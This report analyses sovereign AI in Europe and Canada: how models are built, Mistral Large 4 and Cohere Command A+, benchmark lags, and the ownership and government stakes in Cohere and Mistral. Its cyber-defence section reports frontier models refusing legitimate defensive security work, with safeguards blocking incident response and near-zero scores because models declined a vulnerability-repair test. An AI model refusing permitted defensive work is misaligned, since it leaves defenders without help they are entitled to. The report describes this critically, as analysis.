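The first stage, pretraining on trillions of tokens of text, produces a model that can continue a document but follows instructions poorly. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person grades the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer ends up with the weights, along with the data, code and experienced staff it needs to build a successor, though it still depends on foreign chips.

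Mistral Large 4 is the strongest European model made this way. Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the preview ranked above every other model from outside the United States and China, but below open models from four Chinese developers.

Mistral's Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took roughly two months, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). If the chips ran at the B200's speed and at 40 percent utilisation, they performed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At $4 per chip-hour,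 the training would cost about $22 million. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said the cluster draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026).

Three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. This gain is encouraging for countries with few chips because it came from grading the model's work on tasks rather than from another round of pretraining.

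Mistral advertises Large 4's "clear lineage from inception to release", but outsiders cannot trace much of it, so a government that runs the model has to rely on Mistral's account of its training data. When the company released the Mistral 3 family in 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) criticised it on the European Open Source AI Index for keeping the training data secret while publishing the weights, which makes it impossible to check how the models comply with the law. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on disclosure, gives Mistral no points for naming the main sources of user data in its training.

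The licence lets anyone download, adapt and use the weights, even commercially, but a company that wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. A ministry can therefore run its own copy indefinitely, while a German cloud provider would need a French company's permission to sell Large 4 to town halls. The Mistral 3 family had no such restriction.

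The ministry would not need much hardware to start. A compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). This kind of compression, called quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

### Cohere's Command A+

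Cohere released its best general model, Command A+, in May 2026. It has 218 billion weights and uses 25 billion for each token, according to *Command A+*, a page by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. At one byte per weight, it would fit in the memory of two H200 chips. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets any cloud provider serve it. This licence is less restrictive than the older Command A's, and in licensing, Command A+ is a more sovereign choice than Large 4.

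Cohere has never competed for the highest benchmark scores. In early 2025, none of its models was in Artificial Analysis' top 50, according to the University of Toronto's *Cohere says Command A model edges out LLM competition*, and it marketed Command A on speed and low energy use. A bank or a defence ministry may care more that Cohere cannot switch off its model than about slightly higher benchmark scores. But Cohere's approach leaves Canada's main AI developer with little recent experience of building models near the frontier.

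### Publicly funded models

Switzerland has the most open of the large European models. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. About 40 percent of the text was not English. By the 6*N* rule, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the estimate for Large 4.

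Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss group released the weights, data and training code for Apertus. Another team with enough chips could therefore repeat the whole process, which no outsider can do with Large 4. But Apertus came out without the long reasoning training that the best models of 2025 already had, and it was well behind them from the start.

The EU has spread its money over several projects. One of them, OpenEuroLLM, began in February 2025 and brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. The partners plan a family of open models covering all 24 official EU languages and some others. The budget is €37.4 million over three years, including about €20.6 million from the EU, and EuroHPC provides additional computing time. This budget is around 1 percent of the $3 billion that a frontier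 model might cost a European developer, so the project can produce useful multilingual models but not a rival to Claude. Silo AI in Helsinki, one of the project's two leading partners, has belonged to the American chip maker AMD since 2024.

The EU has also tried competitions. In 2024, its Large AI Grand Challenge gave four small companies €250,000 each and a total of 8 million hours on EuroHPC supercomputers. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used its share to train TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. In October 2025, the Commission announced the larger Frontier AI Initiative to bring leading European developers together to build frontier models.

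| | Mistral Large 4 | Command A+ | Apertus | TildeOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Canada | Switzerland | Latvia |
| Released | October 2026 | May 2026 | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Weights | 1.05 trillion | 218 billion | 70 billion | 30 billion |
| Weights used per token | 49 billion | 25 billion | 70 billion | 30 billion |
| Training text | Not published | Not published | 15 trillion tokens | About 2 trillion tokens |
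| Others may sell it as a service | Only with Mistral's permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why Aleph Alpha stopped

Aleph Alpha once trained large general-purpose models. The largest, part of its Luminous family, had 70 billion parameters. In early 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, the company presented the Luminous family as a match for GPT-3.

To catch up, Aleph Alpha needed much more money than it had. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, but German newspapers later reported that only about €110 million was equity. Much of the rest was research funding and promised orders. In 2024, OpenAI spent around sixty times Aleph Alpha's new equity on compute alone.

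Meanwhile, Meta and Mistral were giving away the weights of models at least as good as Aleph Alpha's. A German ministry that wanted a model on its own machines no longer had to buy one from a German developer. It still needed someone to connect the model to its files, check its answers and document its legal compliance, but this work cost far less to provide than a model. In August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, a software suite for such customers that can run other developers' models. A few weeks later, its co-founder Jonas Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business by itself.

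Aleph Alpha kept a research team and released a model with 7 billion parameters, so it retained some of its expertise. Still, its experience is a warning for governments that rely on national champions. Political support, rich industrial backers and a sales pitch based on sovereignty did not make its model worth buying once a better one was free. Mistral faces the same pressure from Chinese open models today, though it has raised far more money.

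### Continuing from someone else's weights

The second route starts with an existing open-weight model. The developer collects text that was too scarce in the model's training data, such as Latvian court rulings, and resumes training on it, usually mixing in some general text to preserve the model's earlier abilities. The developer may then repeat the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with its own examples.

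Training an existing model further is much cheaper than building one from scratch. Unbabel, a translation company founded in Lisbon, built its first Tower models by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 20 billion tokens in ten languages, 1 percent of the amount Meta had used. A later Tower model, also built on Llama, finished among the top systems in the main international machine-translation contest of 2024, alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

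Small base models have improved since. In August 2026 Willison pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, scored within a point of Chinese models 28 and 63 times its size on the version of Artificial Analysis' index then in use. Training it on another 100 billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^22 operations by the 6*N* rule. At the H100 speed and utilisation used earlier, that is about 11,000 chip-hours, or $22,000. Collecting good text and paying the staff would cost many times more than the chip time.

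A country can keep, run and adjust the resulting model, but somebody else chose its foundations. The new developer inherits any bias or hidden flaw in the base model and usually cannot see the original training data. It also inherits the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. If the tokeniser splits Latvian into many tokens, Latvian text takes more computation to process, and training on more of it will not change that.

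The country also needs a new base model about once a year, and Stock argues that Chinese models may face export controls in future. Foreign acquisition is another risk. The American company TransPerfect bought Unbabel in 2025, so Unbabel's expertise is no longer European-owned, although the weights of its earlier Tower models remain public.

### Small models for one job

The third route is to train a small model to do one thing well. This takes a narrow set of good examples and a modest number of chips, and the developer may not need a foreign base model. Cohere sells separate models for translation, speech recognition, search and reading document layouts.

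Two of them, Embed and Rerank, work together when an official searches a ministry's archive. Embed converts each passage in the archive into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the official's question, and the search software picks the hundred or so passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Rerank then reads the question together with each of those passages and sorts them by relevance. A general model such as Command A+ writes an answer from the few most relevant passages.

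The general model in this chain does not need to store many facts, because the passages supply them, but it does need to decline to answer when they don't contain the answer. *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model answered only 9 percent of the questions in a hard factual test correctly, but ranked first for not making things up. It declined to answer 86 percent of the questions it did not get right. Out of 100 questions, it therefore answered about 9 correctly and 13 wrongly, and declined the other 78. Declining this often is reasonable for a search assistant, though it would be a serious weakness in a model that had to answer from memory.

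The evidence on European languages is more mixed. In the large languages, domestic developers have little to improve on over American models. Mistral lists more than 160 languages for Large 4, but that number doesn't show how well the model handles each one. The case for domestic models is stronger in small languages. Tilde designed TildeOpen's tokeniser so that a sentence takes a similar number of tokens in Latvian or Estonian as in English, which foreign developers have less reason to do.

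A country with excellent translation and search models but no general model of its own still depends on outside suppliers for many other uses of AI. Its specialised models may also lose their market as general ones improve.

### The gap in scores

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests covering office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. In late 2026 Large 4 scored 26 on it (Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*) and Command A+ scored 6. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. Large 4 was slightly above the median of 23 for large open-weight models, and Command A+ was near the bottom of that group. No other Cohere model that Artificial Analysis has tested scores higher than Command A+.

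These scores can't be compared with older ones because the testers have replaced the easier tests with harder ones, on which weak models get very little right. Command A+ scored 37 on the older tests at its release in May, and the model has not got worse since.

The next table compares Large 4 with leading Chinese open-weight models and, for coding agents, with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mistral published the figures for the open-weight models. FrontierCode, a private test by the coding company Cognition, checks whether the people in charge of a software project would accept the model's change. The Cyber Index measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs security flaws.

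| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (US) | 60.9% | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 41% | 19.7% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 40% | 17.8% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 31% | 19.3% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 21% | 17.3% | 41% |

Mistral has caught up with the Chinese developers in coding, which is impressive given the size of its cluster. Its claim to lead in cyber defence is weaker. DeepSeek's model scores 6 points higher than Mistral's on the Cyber Index, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scores 5 points higher. Maier also places Mistral's Large 4 behind the leading Chinese open models on the broader Intelligence Index.

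Large 4 is also slow and fairly expensive. An average Intelligence Index task takes 15 minutes and costs $2.06, compared with about 3 minutes for Command A+.

### From points to months

A model's lag can be measured as the number of days since a leading model first reached the same score. By this measure, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses its own index of many benchmarks and finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January.

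How far open models trail the leading ones depends heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, which probably helps those who are behind more than the leaders. A ministry's own work is more like a private test, since no developer has seen it.

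All these figures describe the best open models, which are Chinese. Large 4 must be more than three months behind, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of it. It is plausibly six months to a year behind, given the wide gap on the Intelligence Index and the larger lag on private tests, but nobody seems to have measured its lag directly.

Command A+ was at least seven months behind the leading models at its release, when Artificial Analysis rated it level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. Cohere has not released a better general model since, which makes the gap at least 13 months by December 2026. The true gap is larger, because Anthropic's bigger models had passed that level before Haiku did.

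### Routine administration

Supporters of sovereign AI often argue that a model some months behind the best is good enough. For routine office work, they are mostly right. Translating a letter will be no harder in 2028 than it is today, so a model that can do it now will still be able to do it then. Cost also matters more than exceptional ability in such work. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation.

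Mozilla offers a rough limit for this argument. It uses data from METR, an American group that measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind. The ratio between them is therefore

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When a closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open model can handle one of about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours. By the same formula, a model nine months behind would handle tasks of about 4 hours, and one 13 months behind a little over 2.

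Most tasks officials give a chatbot would take a person minutes, so even Command A+ should be able to do many of them. But a model's limit here is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is a low standard for a benefits office. Models are reliable only on tasks much shorter than that limit. METR's tasks are also mainly software problems, which may be a poor guide to benefit claims. A government would learn more by giving several hundred of its own past cases to a domestic and a foreign model and having officials mark the results without knowing which model produced them.

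The argument also depends on the tasks staying the same. In another article, Interconnects notes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models must keep catching up. If foreign AI agents become able to process a whole planning application, staff in a country whose model can only summarise it will have to do the rest of the work themselves.

### Software work

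Software is a harder case because programmers now give agents long jobs, and small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 99.5 percent. If a job has 100 steps and neither model corrects its mistakes, the first will finish it correctly about 37 percent of the time and the second about 61 percent.

Domestic models can still do a lot of useful programming. Large 4 scores about the same as GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and uses 47 percent fewer tokens per task. A public IT department could reasonably use it to update old forms, write tests or explain undocumented code.

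But programmers notice the gap when they can choose between models. In a blind comparison for Mistral, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78 percent of cases. A model that is six months behind is probably not good enough for a private software company competing with American firms. A ministry whose code must stay on site may have to accept the lagging model, and should compare it with having no model at all.

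### Cyber defence

Falling behind the frontier is most dangerous in cyber defence, where the attacker may have the stronger model. But defenders sometimes do better with a weaker model that they control. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

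Mistral uses the same problem to sell Large 4. On a test in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then repair it, the preview scored 82 percent, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Maier points out that the test therefore partly measures refusal policy. The result is good evidence that Large 4 will help a defender who asks, but not that it is more skilled than the American models. An agency with access to a version of Mythos with fewer safeguards would probably be better off using that for as long as the US government allowed it.

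Attackers do not need a frontier model either. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Large 4 scores well above GLM-5.3 on the Cyber Index, so a European agency could run it on its own machines to look for the flaws such attackers would find and to repair them faster. Cohere also plans to buy AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix security holes. A domestic model some months behind the frontier is a useful defence against criminals with free models, but an agency facing a state with its own frontier model would also need access to the best foreign model.

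## How ownership ties a developer to a state

A ministry that holds a model's weights can keep running the model whoever buys its developer, but it cannot make the new owner train a successor or keep the engineers in the country. Governments that want a lasting supply of domestic models also try to bind the developer by buying shares in it, signing contracts with it or keeping the legal power to block its sale. Cohere now has commitments to two governments through its merger with Aleph Alpha.

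### The merger from April to November

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan in Berlin on 24 April 2026, with the digital ministers of Canada and Germany present. The two countries had signed a joint declaration on AI two months earlier, and Nolan writes that backers presented the deal as a way to put that commitment into commercial practice.

Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, according to a *Handelsblatt* report that Mukherjee and Pasquini cite. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* describes the deal as effectively an acquisition. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, described it to Reuters in similar terms: "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere" (quoted in Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere*, 2026).

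Press reports valued the combined company at about $20 billion, which made Aleph Alpha's tenth worth about $2 billion. Sales cannot explain that price, since Aleph Alpha had revenue of less than €1 million in 2023, while Cohere's annual recurring revenue has reached $240 million, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). A better explanation, from Stan (2026) in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, is that the German company supplied relationships with government and standing with regulators. The German government was due to become an anchor customer. Aleph Alpha also brought Schwarz Group, the retailer that promised Cohere €500 million on the day of the announcement.

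Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. In April, heise online's *AI Collaboration* reported that the headquarters would stay in Toronto and the Canadians would clearly be in charge. By September the plan was for two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin, with Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Aidan Gomez remains chief executive. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, is to become chief operating officer when the deal closes. Cohere expects the combined company to have more than 1,000 employees.

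It is unclear whether the merger has closed. The September agreement still needed final regulatory approvals, and Stan wrote on 5 October that the companies had not completed it. On 2 November, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) described them as recently merged. A German news agency story of 26 November mentions only that they had agreed to merge.

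### Who owns what

In October, Cohere announced a funding round targeting C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Schwarz Group is leading the round, and the other investors include the Canadian government, Nvidia, Bell Ventures and Inovia Capital. The German news agency dpa clarified in a correction, *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), that the participants did not disclose how much each was investing. The table therefore gives estimates, which assume that Cohere raises the full C$7 billion and that the merger closes on the April terms. The estimates are ranges because it is unclear whether the C$35.7 billion valuation includes the new money.

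| Shareholder | Basis for the estimate | Approximate share after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government | Up to C$1.6 billion | 3.7 to 4.5% |
| Other investors in the round | Up to C$5.4 billion | 13 to 15% |
| Aleph Alpha's shareholders | 10% before the round | 8% |
| Cohere's founders, staff and earlier investors | 90% before the round | 72 to 75% |

Cohere's earlier investors are a mix of American technology companies and Canadian institutions. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists Nvidia, AMD, Salesforce, Oracle and Cisco among them, along with the Business Development Bank of Canada and two Canadian pension investors, PSP Investments and HOOPP. The bank and PSP Investments are federal Crown corporations, so the Canadian state already had an indirect interest in Cohere before October. But both invest at arm's length from ministers, and neither invested in Cohere to keep it in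 Canada.

### Schwarz Group as investor and supplier

Before the merger, Schwarz Group had a seat on Aleph Alpha's supervisory board, and in January 2026 it bought the shares of Bosch, another German investor, to gain more influence, according to heise online's *A political marriage?*. By April it held more than 20 percent of Aleph Alpha, according to Delfineo's (2026) summary of a *Financial Times* report. That stake would become a little under 2 percent of Cohere. If all of Schwarz's €500 million (about C$800 million) turned into shares at the October valuation, it would own roughly 4 percent of Cohere in total, about the same as Canada.

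The €500 million may not all turn into shares. Schwarz Digits called it "structured financing", a term that often covers loans or instruments that convert into shares under set conditions. A lender can demand repayment or forbid new borrowing, which may give it more influence than a 4 percent shareholder.

Schwarz is also set to supply Cohere's cloud computing in Europe through its STACKIT service. Delfineo reports that Cohere's systems will be hosted in an €11 billion data centre that Schwarz is building near Berlin. The site has room for 100,000 AI chips, according to 中财网, as many as the EU wants in its largest gigafactories.

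The arrangement suits German politicians, who wanted the merged company to work from data centres under European law and out of reach of other countries. Schwarz will also probably get some of its money back. If Cohere spent €200 million of the financing on STACKIT, for example, Schwarz would recover that money, less the cost of providing the service, and still hold its full investment. Nvidia is in a similar position, since it invests in Cohere and sells the chips Cohere needs.

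Such deals are common in AI, and a supplier that owns shares in a customer has good reason to keep that customer in business. But Cohere may find it hard to switch suppliers. A European ministry that chose Cohere to avoid depending on an American cloud company could come to depend on a German retailer instead, although German courts could at least enforce its contract.

### Governance safeguards and a one-euro share

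Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in its September press release, and the German government gave some details in November. The government will buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, and the finance ministry has approved the purchase, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026). The stake comes with extensive special rights, which a spokesman for the digital ministry described as "concrete governance guarantees" that protect digital sovereignty. Cohere has committed to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. The government is considering a larger stake.

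A golden share is a tiny holding with special powers. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker. The share lets the president block the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transferring jobs abroad or, in some cases, closing plants.

Neither Cohere nor the German government appears to have published the equivalent list for Cohere. It is therefore unknown whether Germany can veto a sale of the company, whether its rights would bind a new owner, or what it could do if Cohere broke its promises. The commitments the spokesman named, on jobs and investment, are useful to Germany but would not keep a ministry's AI system working.

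A safeguard aimed directly at sovereignty might require Cohere to leave its weights, training code and documentation with a trustee in Germany, who would release them to the government if the company stopped serving German customers. Software buyers have used such arrangements, called escrow, for decades. Escrow would work even if the company had already been sold, though Germany would need engineers who could use the material.

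### What Canada gets for C$1.6 billion

Mark Carney announced Canada's investment on 29 October. Prime Minister of Canada describes it as a commercial investment that will let Canadians share in Cohere's growth. Canada will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on whether it is meeting its commitments. Besides promises on research partnerships and safety, Cohere must

- stay incorporated in Canada and keep its Canadian headquarters,
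- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, and
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030.

The jobs target is ambitious for a company with about 1,000 employees worldwide. The computing target of C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) is also large. At US$2 per chip-hour, that is enough to rent about 17,000 H100s for four years. By comparison, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 newer chips. But the computing target is only slightly more than the government's maximum investment, so Cohere could meet most of it with public money.

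The published commitment on computing also concerns only location, so Cohere could again rent from an American company with a data centre in Canada, as it did in its first federally funded project. Requiring the data centre to be Canadian-owned as well might have raised the price or delayed the work.

Paying in stages gives the government some power, but less with each payment. Suppose there are four payments of C$400 million and Cohere falls behind on its job commitments after the third. The government can withhold the last payment, but C$400 million is about 1 percent of Cohere's valuation, and if Cohere were doing well it could raise that much from private investors. If it were doing badly, it might need the money, but then the government would have to choose between enforcing its conditions and protecting the C$1.2 billion it had already paid.

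### The unpublished terms

The Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms to McIntyre. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have in its direction, and what guaranteed that its technology and operations would stay in Canada. She also asked what would happen if somebody bought Cohere or it missed its targets. Venture capitalists had similar questions about milestones and control, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

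The class of shares also matters to taxpayers. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If Cohere sold for C$10 billion, a government with 4.5 percent of the ordinary shares would get at most C$450 million. With standard preferred shares, it would probably get back its full C$1.6 billion. Cohere's value would have to fall by about three-quarters for the difference to be this large, which is possible because the company is valued at roughly a hundred times its recurring revenue.

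The government may have good reasons to keep some terms confidential, such as the price at which it could sell. Publishing its rights in a takeover seems less likely to do harm. A bidder would learn about them during negotiations anyway, and if the rights are strong, publishing them would discourage unwelcome bids.

### A hypothetical takeover

Suppose in 2029 an American cloud company offers C$50 billion for all of Cohere. Gomez and most of the investors want to accept. The bidder promises to keep the Toronto office and meet the jobs target.

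Canada's published contract terms would not stop this bid, because a wholly owned subsidiary of an American company can be incorporated in Canada, have its headquarters in Toronto and employ thousands of Canadians. Google and Microsoft both have Canadian subsidiaries. The contract might contain an unpublished clause requiring the government's consent to a change of owner, which would be a real obstacle. A clause that only made Cohere repay the C$1.6 billion would add about 3 percent to the cost of the bid.

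Promises about jobs are also hard to enforce after a sale. When U.S. Steel bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007, it made promises to Ottawa about production and employment. It shut down most of its Canadian operations during the financial crisis. The government sued, then settled in 2011 in return for new promises, but by then many of the workers had been out of work for long periods.

The government's shares would not stop the bid either. Canadian company law generally requires two-thirds of the votes cast to approve a merger of this kind, so an opponent needs more than a third of them to block it. Canada would have less than 5 percent, and even if Schwarz and all of Aleph Alpha's other former shareholders joined it, they would have only about 15 percent. Investors in private technology companies often sign a "drag-along" clause, which forces small shareholders to sell when the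 majority does. Canada would need an exemption from any such clause, or a golden share of its own.

Foreign-investment review is much stronger, and it doesn't require the government to own shares in the company. Under the Investment Canada Act, a very large foreign takeover can go ahead only if a minister finds it to be of net benefit to Canada, and the cabinet can block a foreign investment of any size on national-security grounds. The federal government used the first power in 2010 to reject the mining company BHP's US$39 billion bid for Potash Corporation, and the second in 2018 to stop a Chinese state company from buying the builder Aecon.

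Germany could also intervene, because its investment rules cover indirect purchases of German AI companies by non-EU buyers. It could block the bidder from taking over the former Aleph Alpha or set conditions on the takeover, but these rules would not let it stop the sale of the Canadian business. Stan reports that the Netherlands used its review powers in May 2026 to block the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a cloud provider involved in the Dutch digital identity system, even though the deal was worth only €100 million.

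So the legal power to stop the bid existed before Canada invested in Cohere. A minister would still have to use it, possibly against American pressure. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Public ownership might make a minister more willing to block the sale, since a government that has told voters they partly own Cohere would find it embarrassing to approve it. But the government would also gain from a high price. At C$50 billion, its 4.5 percent stake would be worth C$2.25 billion, a profit of C$650 million.

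The bidder could also avoid buying Cohere. In 2024 Microsoft paid the American start-up Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models, and hired most of its staff, including two of its founders. If an American company did the same with Cohere, Cohere would keep its Toronto headquarters and its shareholders but lose the people who could build its next model. Investment review may not apply to such a deal, and no government can forbid engineers to change jobs. The commitment to 1,000 technical jobs might help Cohere replace them, though not quickly.

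Cohere's existing customers would have some protection under any new owner. The owner could refuse to renew their licences, but it could not remotely switch off copies of Cohere's models on customers' own disconnected machines.

### Mistral's shareholders and public contracts

France has tied Mistral to the state with a small public shareholding and large public contracts. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, is an investor. Mistral's best-known European shareholder is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. This gave ASML about 11 percent of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. If ASML bought no more shares in the €3 billion round of September 2026, it now owns between 9 and 10 percent.

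ASML's share is larger than the one Canada will have in Cohere, and European politicians trust the company. But ASML is not a public body. It could sell its share, and it has to follow its shareholders' interests. The US government also has considerable influence over ASML because its machines contain American technology.

Mistral's other investors include the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Nvidia, and South Korea's Samsung Electronics, which led the latest round. A company can raise much of its money abroad and stay under domestic control if the foreign investors hold small stakes without vetoes. Mistral has not published its shareholder agreements, so outsiders cannot confirm that its foreign investors meet these conditions.

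Public contracts also tie developers to states. The French armed forces have had a framework agreement with Mistral since January 2026. France and Germany also plan to use AI from Mistral and SAP, Germany's largest software company, in public administration. According to BMDS, Germany's digital ministry, ministers from both countries would chair a board that directs the cooperation and coordinates the companies' contributions. The four parties meant to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026, but it is unclear whether they did. Other European suppliers could join.

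Under a contract, the state pays nothing until it buys something useful, and it can stop buying if the supplier disappoints. An equity stake gives the company money at once, which it can spend on chips before it has revenue. A developer that has to pay for a large training run therefore benefits more from selling shares to the state, while a ministry that wants a working assistant is better off with a contract.

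A government can write a framework contract so that it ends if a foreign company takes control of the developer. Such a clause would not prevent a sale, but it would make the developer worth less to a foreign buyer. The effect is small unless public customers provide a large part of the developer's revenue. France can also review an investment that gives a buyer from outside the EU control of a sensitive company or more than 25 percent of its votes. France's list of sensitive technologies includes AI.

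Germany is now backing both Cohere and Mistral, which complicates the idea of a single European champion but gives German ministries two suppliers.

### Cohere and the EU's test of control

Stan observes that nobody has tested Cohere's claim to be sovereign against the EU's proposed rules. Cohere would probably fail the test for the two highest levels under the published text of the Cloud and AI Development Act. Both levels exclude cloud providers controlled by a company established outside the EU, and Cohere has promised the Canadian government that it will stay a Canadian company.

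The Berlin headquarters does not change this, because Cohere's German business would be a subsidiary of a Canadian parent, and an auditor would have to trace control up to that parent. The stakes of Schwarz Group and the German government are too small to give Europe control unless the special rights are much stronger than the government has suggested. If Cohere reincorporated in Germany to satisfy the EU, it would break one of the main conditions of Canada's investment.

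One of Cohere's two possible ways round the problem at level 3 is for the European Commission to recognise Canada as a country whose companies may qualify. Canada meets the data protection requirement at least in part, because the EU has treated its privacy law for businesses as adequate since 2001. The trade agreement between Canada and the EU opens many public contracts to both sides, although Ottawa's newer policy of buying Canadian could count against Canada. The condition on foreign sanctions may be the hardest to meet, because Canadian sanctions bind Canadian companies abroad, and Ottawa sometimes sanctions people and organisations that the EU does not.

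Recognition would not remove American influence either. Before the merger, Cohere described itself as having headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco, according to Mila. American courts have jurisdiction over its operations in San Francisco. Its American investors are less of a problem if none of them can block its decisions.

The other way is for STACKIT to be the provider. Schwarz Group owns STACKIT, and its machines are in Europe. The Act grades cloud services, not the models that run on them. STACKIT could license the weights from Cohere and run them with its own EU staff. An auditor might then treat the model as a foreign software component, which level 3 allows with safeguards. But if Cohere's engineers in Toronto helped run the service, Cohere would be a subcontractor and the rule on control would apply to it.

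France already has a similar arrangement with an American supplier. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, offers Google's cloud technology from data centres in France. If a German retailer can make Cohere's models sovereign by running them, a French defence company should be able to do the same with Google's technology. However, a cloud platform needs constant updates from its maker, while Cohere can hand over a finished model once.

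Neither way qualifies for level 4, which bars foreign control over the software's development. The Commission's older Cloud Sovereignty Framework specifies EU-designed AI at SEAL-3, so a service built on a model from Toronto could probably reach only SEAL-2. A service built on a model designed by the Heidelberg centre might rate higher, which gives Cohere a commercial reason to keep real research there.

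Most public services will not need levels 3 or 4, so Cohere could still sell to much of Europe's public sector. It would face the most difficulty with defence, justice and border control, where customers have the strongest reasons to pay extra for sovereignty.

### The case for champions

Gomez argues that democracies should concentrate their money. "We have to back champions and not spread our bets," he told Nolan. In his view, each country would have a domestic company in control of its infrastructure and would find trusted foreign partners for the layers of the AI stack it did not own.

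The argument rests on fixed costs, because a frontier model costs about the same to develop whether its maker serves one country or fifty. If Canada divided its C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) among ten developers, each would get about US$110 million, a small fraction of the roughly $3 billion that a frontier model programme might cost. Even if Cohere received all of the government's money, it could not pay for such a programme, but it could with the whole C$7 billion round (about US$5 billion).

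Gomez has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since Canada has chosen Cohere as its champion. The argument is also stronger for frontier models than for most of what governments buy. A translation model or a search assistant costs far less, and several companies could compete to make one. Cohere's best general model is well behind Mistral's, so the Canadian government is betting that a lack of money has held the company back.

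### Lock-in, picking winners and private money

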